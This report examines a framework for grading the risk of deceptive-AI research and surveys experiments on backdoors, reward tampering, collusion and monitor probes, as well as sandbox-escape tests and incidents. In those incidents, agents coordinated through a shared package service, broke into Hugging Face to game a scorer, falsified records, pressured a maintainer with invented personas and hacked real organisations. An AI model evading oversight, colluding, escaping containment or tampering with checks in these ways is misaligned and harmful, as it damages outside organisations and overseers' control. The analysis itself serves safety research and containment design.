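Starace and colleagues grade research by what it could enable, regardless of what the researchers say it is for, because nobody can verify motives at scale and because people who use a published method may not share its inventors' motives. An ethics board may be right to believe a team that says it wants to protect the public, but that aim does not bind anyone who later copies the method. Similarly, a microbe is equally infectious whether a scientist wants to make a vaccine or a weapon.

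Their hardest case is an experiment by Dogra and co-authors to understand how language models mislead without lying. They built an AI lobbyist that drafts amendments to real bills in the US Congress and hides which company would benefit. A second model tries to identify the company, and the lobbyist rewrites the text until the second model fails. The data paired 4,500 bills with companies they might affect, and human evaluators judged 82.6 percent of the hidden benefits to be substantial. A dishonest lobbyist could use the method as published, so the work is at level 4 despite its defensive purpose.

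The rule is right for choosing precautions. A good purpose may justify an experiment, but it doesn't make the resulting weights safer to leave unsecured.

However, the framework doesn't entirely exclude purpose from the grade. The full description of level 1 says that the deception "serves a beneficial purpose". And when Starace and colleagues grade the insecure-code experiment of Betley and co-authors, they count the beneficence pillar as compromised because they see no benefit. Betley's team presumably thought that learning about emergent misalignment was a benefit. Because the beneficence pillar makes the grade depend partly on purpose, a team could exploit it by describing its project as educational. It would be cleaner to leave beneficence to the board that decides whether the research should happen.

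### Eight published experiments

Starace and colleagues tested the scale on eight existing experiments, two at each level.

| Experiment | What the researchers built | Pillars | Severity | Reversibility | Scale | Vulnerability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aitchison and co-authors | A hidden-role player that predicts what others will believe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dewey and co-authors | Solly, which bluffs at Liar's Poker | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
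| Xu and colleagues | Werewolf agents that speak freely | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Meta | Cicero, which negotiates in Diplomacy | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Betley and co-authors | A model that writes insecure code without a warning | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Hubinger and co-authors | Models with hidden triggers for bad behaviour | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Dogra and co-authors | A lobbyist that hides who benefits | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
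| Denison and co-authors | A model led from flattery to tampering with its own reward | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The Werewolf agents are graded above the two game players at level 1 because they use free language, and an agent that writes persuasive paragraphs in the game could in principle write them in any chat room. Laboratories therefore have a useful incentive to limit agents to a fixed list of moves, since doing so lowers their risk level.

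The Werewolf agents' grade is less certain than its row of 2s suggests. When scoring the model for scale, Starace and colleagues write that it could run in any text-based chat environment, but elsewhere in the paper they write that its weights are tied to Werewolf and only the process transfers. If the first statement is right, the model might affect a whole platform, which scores 3. No published experiment settles which statement is right.

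The count of compromised pillars is also a problem. Starace and colleagues count two for the Werewolf agents, non-maleficence and explicability. For Cicero they count autonomy, because players couldn't make informed decisions about a partner who hid its plans. A person whom a stolen Werewolf model persuades to reveal a password surely can't make an informed decision either. Adding autonomy makes three, and the scoring table has no entry for three partly compromised pillars. A cautious grader would give a 3, which would move the best-known example of training a deceptive coalition up a level.

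Cicero is a strange case because Meta was trying to make it honest. Meta trained the dialogue model on a truthful subset of games, but a filter rejected messages that would reveal a hostile plan, so Cicero sent friendly messages while it prepared to attack. It played 40 games against 82 people who did not know that one of their opponents was an AI. Starace and colleagues justify a grade of 2 by pointing out that the players had joined a recreational league and that the board resets after each game. They also concede that nobody would have thought to grade Cicero before it existed, because nobody planned or expected the deception.

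Under the highest-score rule, the experiment by Betley and co-authors is at level 3 because it scores 3 for pillars, although its average score is exactly 2, the same as for the Werewolf agents. Starace and colleagues call it indefensible to treat the two equally, because the insecure-code model exists only to do undetected harm. Still, if graders instead averaged the scores and rounded to the nearest whole number, only Betley's and Denison's experiments would change level, each dropping by one.

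### An illustration with one project at three levels

This example and its scores are invented. Suppose a laboratory trains three copies of a language model to play a text game as a hidden team, and rewards them when the other players believe their joint story. Later it gives the agents a shared mailbox and a tool for requesting payments in a company's test system, which can send messages to real employees. Finally, it adds a monitor that reads the agents' messages, and rewards the agents when the monitor fails to detect their lies.

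| Stage | Pillars | Severity | Reversibility | Scale | Vulnerability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team lies in a text game | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Same team with shared tools | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Same tools, plus reward for escaping detection | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

At the first stage, the project resembles that of Xu and colleagues and gets the same scores. The shared tools raise three of them. A false invoice that one agent sends and two others confirm can cause lasting losses (severity), the agents can reach everybody on the company's system (scale), and the employees' autonomy is now also at risk (pillars). Reversibility stays at 2 because banks can sometimes recall a payment. If the mailbox were simulated, a grader could defend a 2 for scale, but the agents would still be practising office fraud, so the severity score should not fall much.

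The last stage is hard to grade because the framework's written description and its scores can disagree. The description puts any mechanism optimised to evade detection at level 4, but the formal level is the highest score on five dimensions, and evasion isn't one of them. The 4 for reversibility follows the treatment of Denison and co-authors, whose model learned to alter the tests that would have exposed it. A grader who thought the laboratory could install a better monitor might give a 3. The scores would then put the stage at level 3, despite the written description. It seems wise to follow the description here, since the purpose of the last stage is to defeat a safeguard.

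"Detection" also needs a definition. Every hidden-role player tries to avoid detection by the other players, and Aitchison's agent, which is at level 1, explicitly chooses moves that keep its role secret. Level 4 makes sense only if "detection" means detection by overseers or security systems. A team that used its trained villagers as prototype monitors would be on the boundary of level 4, because its werewolves would learn to evade the other players and the monitors at the same time.

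### When deception emerges without a plan

Starace and colleagues assign research to level 3 when deceptive behaviours "may emerge unpredictably within the system". Read literally, this criterion could cover much multi-agent training, including work they put at level 2. They describe Cicero's deception as emergent, and the agents playing werewolves in Xu and colleagues' study began defending each other without a list of tactics to copy.

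There is plenty of evidence that AI agents deceive without being asked to. Milkowski and Weninger conclude from earlier research that deception emerges when agents are trained with partial information and social rewards. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* reports some deception in negotiations even when the prompt didn't specify a style. For *DecepEval* (2026), researchers gave nine leading models 1,532 professional tasks, each in a neutral version and in one that added pressure, incentives, opportunity or conflict. The additions increased deception in every model, including those that rarely deceived in the neutral version.

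Competition has a similar effect. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had AI agents bid against each other for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each bidder knew its own abilities and costs, the client saw only what the bidders said, and an auditor model saw everything. Even when nobody mentioned deception, 84 to 94 percent of single-round sessions contained at least one falsehood, depending on the model. Explicit permission to deceive raised this only slightly, to 90 to 98 percent.

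The agents could then study a finished session and rewrite their own instructions, with no change to their weights. In the setting that permitted deception, the win rate of the model Qwen3-Max rose from 12 to 56 percent, and a larger share of its statements were deceptive. One falsehood per session is a low threshold, and the auditor was a language model, although its verdicts agreed well with people's. Even so, the experiment suggests that a laboratory's agents can become more deceptive without further training.

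If the clause about emergence covers all of this, nearly every competitive experiment with language models belongs at level 3, which requires registration, progress reports and outside review. That seems excessive for a university group that teaches agents to negotiate the price of a used bicycle. But if only the five scores determine the level, the clause has no effect. One could also argue that deception in nine sessions out of ten is predictable.

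The clause fits the case studies better if it applies only when deception may spread beyond the task the agents were trained on. The misbehaviour of Betley's model spread far beyond code, which is a good reason for level 3. Cicero, by contrast, misled people about the game it was trained to play. On this narrower reading, the Werewolf agents stay at level 2 until somebody finds them backing up false stories outside the game.

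Nobody can know this before training, so the first grade has to be provisional. A team could move the project up a level if copies saved during training show more unprompted deception in unrelated tasks. It could also adopt level 3's behaviour logs and stopping thresholds from the start, since they take little work and are the safeguards most likely to catch unexpected problems.

### People count, but agents don't

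None of the five dimensions measures how many agents take part or whether they work together. Scale is the number of possible victims, so hundreds of agents that break into one company could score lower than a single agent that misleads a thousand customers. The first stage of the invented project above would have received the same scores with one lying agent as with three.

Coordination may deserve its own score. *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of three in a simulated trading firm. An agent received a confidential tip about an upcoming merger, which would be illegal to trade on. In the teams, one agent gathered information, the next recommended a strategy, and the third made the decision and reported to the manager. No prompt told the agents to use the tip, hide it or coordinate a lie. Across seven models and a range of instructions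 and pressures, single agents made the illegal trade in 35.4 percent of runs and teams in 68.2 percent. Single agents traded, concealed the reason and kept concealing it when the manager asked directly in 31.0 percent of runs, and teams did so in 62.2 percent.

Persistent deception doubled with teams, mostly because they traded illegally more often. Among runs with an illegal trade, about 88 percent of single-agent runs (31.0 ÷ 35.4) and 91 percent of team runs (62.2 ÷ 68.2) ended in persistent deception. The teams also divided the work into roles, so the number of agents may not explain the difference. Passing a tip through an agent whose only job is to recommend trades could make the tip look more like ordinary business information.

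Starace and colleagues acknowledge that their dimensions may be incomplete, and they list deception that emerges in multi-agent systems among the areas where others should try the scale. They considered scoring how close an experiment is to real life, but decided that this overlaps with scale, severity and reversibility and would count the same thing twice. Coordination overlaps with those dimensions too, since several liars can usually do more damage than one, so Starace and colleagues might object to adding it for the same reason.

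Double counting is a problem for averages and totals, but under a highest-score rule, an extra dimension changes the level only if it scores higher than all the others, which means it captured something they missed. A coordination score could reflect whether the agents support each other's stories, whether they adapt to a partner, and whether they can defeat a monitor that checks each of them separately. Xu and colleagues' werewolves do at least the first of these.

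### Who scores, and how strictly

Starace and colleagues designed the scale and also produced all eight gradings and a ninth grading of their own research. They report that the graders worked independently and then compared their evaluations. They acknowledge that outsiders might judge severity and vulnerability differently, to an unknown degree, and call for a study in which graders with different backgrounds score the same papers.

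Their own project shows why this is needed. They built a deceptive character for a text-based role-playing game. It infers what a player wants, then gives advice that sounds helpful but serves the opposite goal. The players were language models with 36 different personality profiles. The character changed their behaviour by 7.3 percentage points on average, and by 15.1 points among those that liked to explore. True statements and selective framing made up 95.8 percent of its successful deceptions.

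Starace and colleagues gave this project a 2 in every dimension. Under reversibility, they note that safety training doesn't prevent the deception, fact-checking doesn't detect it, and no defence against the design has been demonstrated. Yet Hubinger and co-authors received a 3 for reversibility partly because safety training failed, and Dogra received a 4 partly because there was no stable defence. The low score may still be right, because the character works only in its own game and its effects were modest. But an independent grader could easily have put the project at level 3, which would have required its authors to develop a way to detect the deception.

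The highest-score rule makes such disagreements more important. Suppose that a project deserves five 2s, and that for each dimension there is a 10 percent chance, independent of the others, that a grader gives a 3. The chance that the project ends up at level 3 or above is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

The numbers are hypothetical, but the rule does err towards grading research too high, because one high score is enough to raise the level and a low one can't bring it back down. Starace and colleagues respond to this objection by saying that the rule is deliberately conservative, that how much it over-grades is an empirical question, and that the damage from under-grading is harder to undo. This is a fair answer if the extra safeguards add little burden. It is less convincing at level 4, where unnecessary secrecy could keep a useful warning from the people who need it.

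Teams that grade themselves could also grade too low, because a lower score means less work. Adoption is voluntary, and Starace and colleagues concede that without support from existing institutions the safeguards are only recommendations. They suggest that ethics boards ask for a DRL grade, that conferences require one with each submission, and that funders attach stricter review to level 3 and above. Of these, conferences are the most likely to reach companies, if those companies want to publish.

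Grades can also go out of date. A model trained to play Werewolf that nobody could easily adapt in 2026 might be adaptable in an afternoon by 2028. Starace and colleagues leave open who should notice such changes and reassess the grade.

### The duty to develop a remedy

From level 3 up, anyone who creates a deceptive capability must also develop ways to detect and mitigate it, and must publish the defence along with any disclosure of the capability. However, a remedy may not exist. Starace and colleagues rely heavily on the finding of Hubinger and co-authors that standard safety training failed to remove planted deception, and they acknowledge that their rule requires something the field doesn't yet know how to do. They see this as a sign of where research is most urgent, not as a flaw in the rule.

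At level 3, researchers have to develop detection methods and test mitigations, but they don't have to reach any particular success rate, so a team could comply with a detector that hardly works. Minimum standards are mentioned only at level 4, and they aren't defined there.

Mitigation has improved since Hubinger's experiment of 2024. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a likely reason why safety training failed in that experiment. The model already behaves well without its trigger, so there is little to correct. One workaround is to plant a second, harmless trigger that displaces the unknown one, and then remove the second. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), the first step erased about 56 percent of the original triggers over 115 experiments, and the second step removed almost all the rest. But with up to four planted triggers in the same model, the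 first step erased only about 36 percent.

Other methods target deception that nobody planted. Onyame and colleagues trained a small model on general examples of honesty, none of which involved insider trading. They then had larger models write their own answers and pushed their choice of each next word towards the small model's. When the firm's survival was at stake and the instructions stressed ethics, the rate of persistent deception by teams fell from 80 to 3 percent. Simpler training on honest answers had a weaker effect, cutting the rate across all conditions from 62 to 30 percent.

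A third approach makes deception unprofitable. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, train an agent against a monitor that reads everything the agent did and writes an accusation if it finds a deception. A separate verifier checks the accusation. The agent's payoff is:

payoff = visible reward − λ × verified deception

If a false report of success gains the agent 1 point, and the monitor proves half of such reports false at a penalty of λ each, lying loses the agent points on average once λ is above 2. The monitor gets 0 for correctly reporting that an agent was honest and −c for a false accusation. If the verifier's scores are off by less than c/2 on average, the correct report still scores higher, so the monitor has no reason to invent accusations. In tests with three small models, the method reduced deception more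 than rival methods did. However, it dealt with single agents, not a team whose members cover for each other.

These results make the duty look more achievable for ordinary models. But none of them involved agents that had practised deceiving together over thousands of games, and such agents may be harder to reform.

Detecting coalitions is in a worse state. Rose mostly tested groups of four agents with two colluders, and tested groups of eight only briefly. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* found that a published probe could not tell colluders from agents that had received the same instruction and refused. It scored 0.46, where guessing would score 0.5. The best new probe separated them perfectly, but its score fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction from the agents' context. A probe trained on agents' free choices scored 0.73, and caught 45 percent of attempts while raising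 false alarms on 1 percent of honest discussions.

The probe would not be accurate enough for routine monitoring. If one discussion in 1,000 involved collusion, 100,000 discussions would contain 100 colluding groups and 99,900 honest ones. The probe would catch 45 of the colluding groups and wrongly flag about 999 of the honest ones, so roughly 96 percent of its alarms would be false.

The duty also doesn't specify whom the remedy should protect. Retraining a model makes that copy more honest but doesn't change a stolen copy. A probe needs access to a model's internal activity, which a fraudster running stolen weights will not provide. The victims would have only the agents' words to judge by. In 57 percent of the collusion attempts in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, no colluder argued publicly for the group's secret choice before the vote. At the same false-alarm rate, the best reader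 of public positions caught only 5 percent of attempts.

A laboratory could technically fulfil the duty with a probe that protects only itself. For a project at level 3 or 4, a better test would be whether the people an escaped copy might deceive could use the defence, and how many attempts at deception it would catch at a false-alarm rate they would tolerate. If it would catch almost none, the laboratory could still keep the agents in a game with fixed moves until somebody finds a better defence.

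## Isolating agents while they run

Confining agents to a game works only if they can't reach anything outside it. A language model can only produce text, so a separate program reads that text and carries out the agent's actions, such as running a command or sending an email. A sandbox restricts what that program can do for the agent and where it can do it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, keeps this program outside the sandbox and sends each command into it. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* sorts isolation into three kinds. Tool isolation limits which actions an agent can take. Host isolation stops the agent from taking over the computer that runs its commands. Network isolation controls which other systems the agent can contact.

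AISI wrote this guidance for tests of AI agents in general, so it needs some adapting for agents that practise deceiving together. An agent that only plays Werewolf needs no tools, because the program that runs the game can pass its speeches and votes to the other players. The laboratory can withhold all other access, with host and network isolation as a backup in case the game program has a flaw. Isolation becomes much more important once the agents have tools.

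### What each layer is for

A laboratory might train three agents to back up each other's false reports in a fictional office with simulated email and payment systems. It could use eight layers of protection.

| Layer | What it should prevent | In the invented office |
|---|---|---|
| Separate machines | An agent that breaks out of its workspace reaches other agents or the laboratory's own systems | Each agent has its own virtual machine |
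| No outside network | Agents contact or attack outsiders | The mail server is a simulation with no route to the internet |
| No real credentials | Agents use real accounts after another barrier has failed | Passwords work only inside the simulation |
| No shared writable services | Agents leave each other messages that nobody monitors | The simulated mail server is the only thing the agents share |
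| Limits on time and computing | Agents search for a way out for days | Each run ends after a fixed number of messages, and the agents keep no files |
| Records out of reach | Agents hide what they did | A program outside the sandbox records each message before delivering it |
| Live monitoring | Staff learn of a problem only after the harm | Someone gets an alert when an agent tries to contact anything except the mail server |
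| A tested shutdown | Agents, or files they left behind, survive an order to stop | Staff practise stopping every copy and wiping its machine |

Communication between the agents needs the most care. The laboratory can't forbid it, because the agents are supposed to learn to support each other's stories. It can give them one channel that records everything, and check that they share no other storage they can write to. Agents can leave each other messages in a shared folder or a store of software packages, even if nobody designed it for that.

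Several layers are much better than one only if they fail independently. Suppose the virtual machine and the network filter each fail in one run out of 100. If the failures are independent, both fail in one run out of 10,000. But if the same administrator password gives access to both, an agent that finds it can get past both, and the second layer adds very little protection.

### Testing a sandbox safely

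Testing whether a sandbox holds requires letting an agent try to break out of it. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) do this with one sandbox inside another. The inner one is a container, a walled-off part of a computer that shares the core of its operating system with the rest of the machine. The outer one is a virtual machine, which has its own operating system. A file in the virtual machine, outside the container, holds a secret text. An agent that reads it has escaped from the container but is still inside the virtual machine.

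The SandboxEscapeBench benchmark has 18 tasks. The researchers deliberately gave each container a known weakness, such as a careless setting or an old flaw in the operating system. They graded the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need. Large models usually escaped at the two easiest levels, which a professional could solve in less than half an hour. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40 percent of attempts at level 3, and no model succeeded at level 4 or 5. Many attempts cost only about a dollar.

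Within two months of publication, the team found that Claude Mythos Preview had saturated the benchmark, meaning that the tasks were too easy to measure its ability. Part of the improvement may come from a larger token budget, since the newer models could use 100 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt and the earlier ones only 2.5 million. Success rose steadily as the budget grew, which is a reason to limit agents' computing.

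The benchmark does not show that agents can escape from a container with no known weakness. It also leaves out escapes from the virtual machine, and nobody monitored the agents or tried to stop them. But agents found four routes to the secret text that the researchers had not intended, two of them because the researchers had left the virtual machine's default login details in place. Even specialists in sandboxing can leave such gaps, so a second barrier behind the first seems well worth adding.

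The outer machine in the nested design protected the laboratory's computers, but it would not have prevented harm elsewhere, because the agents in these tests had an internet connection.

### Why groups are harder to hold

A barrier that almost always holds against one agent may not hold against many. As an illustration, suppose that 1,200 agents are looking for a gap and that each independently has a 0.1 percent chance of finding one. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

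1 − (1 − 0.001)¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

To bring the group's chance of an escape down to 1 percent, the laboratory would have to reduce each agent's chance to about 1 in 120,000. Ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal the problem, because staff who tested a single agent 100 times would have a 90 percent chance of seeing no escape.

Assuming that the agents are independent is unrealistic, because copies of one model tend to notice and overlook the same things. The true figure could therefore be lower than 70 percent. But the calculation also leaves out communication. On average, only about one of the 1,200 agents would find the gap alone, but if they shared a message board, the rest could use it within minutes.

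Blocking direct connections between agents may also fail to isolate them. A laboratory could block all 719,400 pairwise connections among 1,200 agents and still leave the agents connected through a single service that they can all read from and write to.

Communication also weakens time limits. A time limit works on a single agent because the agent's progress ends with the run. In a group, an agent about to run out of time can pass its notes to one that has just started.

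Anderson argues that a group of individually safe agents can be unsafe, because many safety properties do not carry over from individuals to groups. One is corrigibility, which means accepting correction or shutdown. He cites a proof of concept by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond in which agents that are corrigible individually are not corrigible together. For instance, if three agents each stop when told but first hand the unfinished task to another agent, the task continues even though every agent obeys.

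Monitoring can fail in the same way. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that the hacking group GTG-1002 had used Claude for a spying campaign. One instance of Claude divided the campaign into tasks that looked harmless and others carried them out, so monitoring that judged each task separately missed the campaign's purpose. A monitor for agents that deceive together also needs to read their messages as a group, not one at a time.

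Anderson recommends that the monitor be a different model from the agents, ideally from a different family, because whatever makes one copy of a model go wrong may do the same to other copies. He also reports evidence that groups of agents are less of a threat than feared. Anthropic found that coordinated agents discovered about as many software flaws as separate agents with the same amount of computing. Papadopoulos and co-authors found that the spread of bad ideas between agents is easy to limit at present, although Anderson suspects that this spread is hard to simulate realistically.

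### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym. The evaluation measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software, and was not designed to train agents to deceive or form coalitions. About 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to, among other things, be persistent and collaborate with other agents. Most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

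OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own container without direct internet access, but all of them could get software from the same package service. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents that were stuck searched for other routes and noticed traces of other agents in the package service. One left a message there asking for help, and three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

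Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents eventually joined the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never joined the board, but those already on it were easy to recruit. After one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board joined the attack.

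Some agents on the board acted somewhat like managers. The agent that started the board passed its findings to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent then sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents recruited volunteers for risky experiments, choosing agents that had little budget left to lose.

The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked. They already had a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers without the attack.

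### Which barriers failed

The ban on internet access failed because it covered only direct connections. The package service could fetch files from the internet, and an unknown flaw in it let agents use its connection. A separate network filter blocked one agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, but the agent then bypassed the filter and got out through the package service.

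Agents could also write to the package service, and until early July many shared the same login for it, so they turned it into their first message board without exploiting any flaw. Once online, they found real Hugging Face logins that users had accidentally made public. A laboratory can keep its own logins out of a sandbox but can't control those that strangers have leaked, so losing network isolation also weakened the protection against agents using real accounts.

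Several warnings came before the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first message for others on the package service |
| About May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the service, and an OpenAI team notices messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A security alert leads responders to the evaluation, but on-call staff advise that they need not stop it |
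| July 5 | After an outage, responders find that agents have had administrator control of the service, and take it offline |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes cyber evaluations with a rebuilt service |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| July 19–20 | After another alert, OpenAI stops the evaluation and discovers the connection |

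Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response. It also reports that the leaders of incident response did not know in early July how significant the message board was, although another team had noticed the messages in May.

The repair in early July shows the danger of fixing only a single flaw. OpenAI removed the shared login from new work and blocked the route that agents had used to gain control. But all the agents still shared the rebuilt service and could write to it, and it could still reach the outside world. The agents found another flaw within about a day of the restart. For agents that share discoveries, removing the service would have been a safer repair.

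### What the monitors did not see

OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work, to measure what the models could do. The agents also ran without the standing instructions and the automatic review of riskier actions that OpenAI's products have. In later experiments, the company found that its usual product set-up could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. These results are preliminary and OpenAI's own, and it ran the experiments after it knew what to look for.

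The more important gap was the limited monitoring of the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI had focused this monitoring on its staff's use of coding agents and had not fully extended it to research. OpenAI says its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, which is plausible because the agents wrote openly about cheating. But agents that have practised deception may not write down their plans, so a laboratory that trains them should also monitor their actions and network connections, which are harder to disguise.

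Some of the agents' records were also unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 (about 7 percent) of the transcripts they examined. At least a fifth of the agents had shown clear interest in altering their records. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the attempts at tampering it observed affected the logs that its scoring programs and monitors read. The two findings may concern different records or attempts, but neither report settles this. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report when they published theirs.

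The false entries were possible because part of each record depended on software that the agents had taken over. The laboratory with the invented office could avoid this by recording messages at the mail server, on a machine the agents cannot control, and comparing that copy with the agents' transcripts. Any mismatch would be a reason to stop the run.

### Stopping the agents

Most of the attack on Hugging Face ended without anyone deciding to stop it. Early on July 12, many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they suspect that an outside process ended the runs unexpectedly. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day, a week before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible.

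When OpenAI did act, it had to remove much more than the running agents. In the first hours of July 20, its staff deleted 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. By July 23, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work with this family of models, but on July 29 it found one more version running.

Files can also carry an attack from one group of agents to the next. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left in the package service and used them to regain administrator control. A shutdown that ends every process but keeps the shared storage would leave such keys in place. To test its shutdown procedure, a laboratory could plant a harmless file during a practice run, order a shutdown, and check whether a new group of agents can find the file.

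After the incident, OpenAI removed the package service from this research environment, and it now requires risky code to run in virtual machines behind two separate network barriers. High-risk work can no longer reach the internet directly or through another service, although some of it may use a store of saved web pages. OpenAI also uses its own models to search for gaps in these defences.

OpenAI has extended its monitoring of written reasoning to the training and evaluation of its most advanced models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI is also developing a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds to an alert.

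An hour would probably have been fast enough in July, because the agents took almost 13 hours to go from running their first commands on one Hugging Face machine to controlling several groups of machines. But this account of the changes comes from OpenAI, and Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to examine them. Someone also still has to decide to stop the agents. In June, responders traced an alert to the right evaluation within its first days but let it continue.

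### Two other failures of isolation

AISI had its own incident in the same month. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs agents took forbidden actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 forbidden actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

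The other incident involved Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models in Irregular's test environment broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic believed the models had no internet access and told them so, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also broke into outside organisations during Irregular's tests. Irregular stressed that this was not a sandbox escape.

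| | OpenAI | AISI | Irregular, with Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Forbidden, but agents got through | Allowed on purpose | Left open by mistake |
| Size | About 1,200 agents on the board, 700 in the attack | 10 of 122 runs | 6 of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed |
| Cooperation between agents | Extensive | Some | None reported |
| Discovery | Security alert, six days after the break-in ended | Security alert, on about the fourth day | Review of old transcripts, up to three months later |

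These incidents show that isolation can fail through a sophisticated attack, a deliberate choice or a simple mistake. None of the evaluations trained agents to deceive together, so the incidents can't show how often that kind of research would go wrong. Simple mistakes are the easiest of the three to prevent, because staff can try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before a run. Anthropic acknowledges that careful checks of this kind could have helped.

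AISI's agents ran in separate sandboxes, but the public internet gave them a shared place to write. One left messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Access to an outside network therefore undermines two layers, because it lets agents reach both strangers and each other.

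In Irregular's case, Claude had reason to think that the real companies were part of the exercise, because Anthropic had told it that the whole environment was a simulation. One model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Another, Mythos 5, considered that possibility but convinced itself otherwise. Agents in a game or an invented office could make a similar mistake, such as sending a false invoice to a real person they take for another character. The laboratory therefore shouldn't rely on agents to tell real people from simulated ones.

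### People as part of the barrier

In the most serious incident at AISI, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to accept the code. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI concludes that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance and could easily have been different.

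A team of agents trained to deceive together could be better at persuading staff than a single agent posing as several people. SandboxEscapeBench would not reveal this ability, because it does not test whether agents can persuade staff. A laboratory could pass every test in the benchmark and still have an employee who gives an agent network access because two other agents confirmed the need for it.

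Sandboxed agents may also learn who supervises them. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes a test in which researchers placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on their research platform. Despite their precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred one operator's identity and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. This is mostly harmless if the agent can't use the information, but a team of deceptive agents could use it to tailor a story to a particular supervisor.

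The laboratory can reduce this risk by giving agents no way to send requests to staff. If an experiment needs such requests, someone should check them against records from outside the sandbox, and three agents' matching accounts should count as one source. When people take part as players, the game program should pass on only the game's text, without files or working links. Players should also know that the agents may lie, and that any request from an agent to do something outside the game is not part of it.

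## Controlling access to the trained models, data and methods

After the laboratory with the invented office ends its last run, the three agents' weights remain on a disk, where the sandbox can't protect them. If the laboratory trained an open model with 8 billion weights, about the size of the one Xu and colleagues used for Werewolf, then at two bytes per weight the result is a 16-gigabyte file, which fits on a USB stick.

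### One model from training to deletion

The base model is public, so anybody at the laboratory with enough computing power could train it. An unauthorised person would lack the reward, the training data and the simulated office. The laboratory can keep these apart from its other code and require two people to approve every run that uses them. The approvers should record how many copies of the model the run will save and when the laboratory will delete them.

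A training run can leave more copies of a model to protect than researchers expect. A run of 2,000 steps that saves a copy every 100 steps leaves 20. Researchers need the early copies to see when the deception appeared, but the nineteenth probably deceives about as well as the twentieth, so it needs the same protection.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND recommends keeping all copies of a model's weights on a few monitored systems with controlled access. A thief could bypass the protections on those systems by stealing a single extra copy from a less secure machine. For the laboratory, this means storing encrypted weights on one server and none on laptops.

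People can run a model without being able to copy it. Most researchers only need to send it text and read the replies, so the laboratory can give 15 people an interface for that and let only two administrators handle the weight files. Some of the experts RAND interviewed wanted to cut the number of people with access to a company's weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. A small project can easily meet that limit.

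Someone who can use the agents only through an interface can still collect enough of their replies to train another model to imitate them, a technique known as distillation. Limiting the number of requests per login slows this down.

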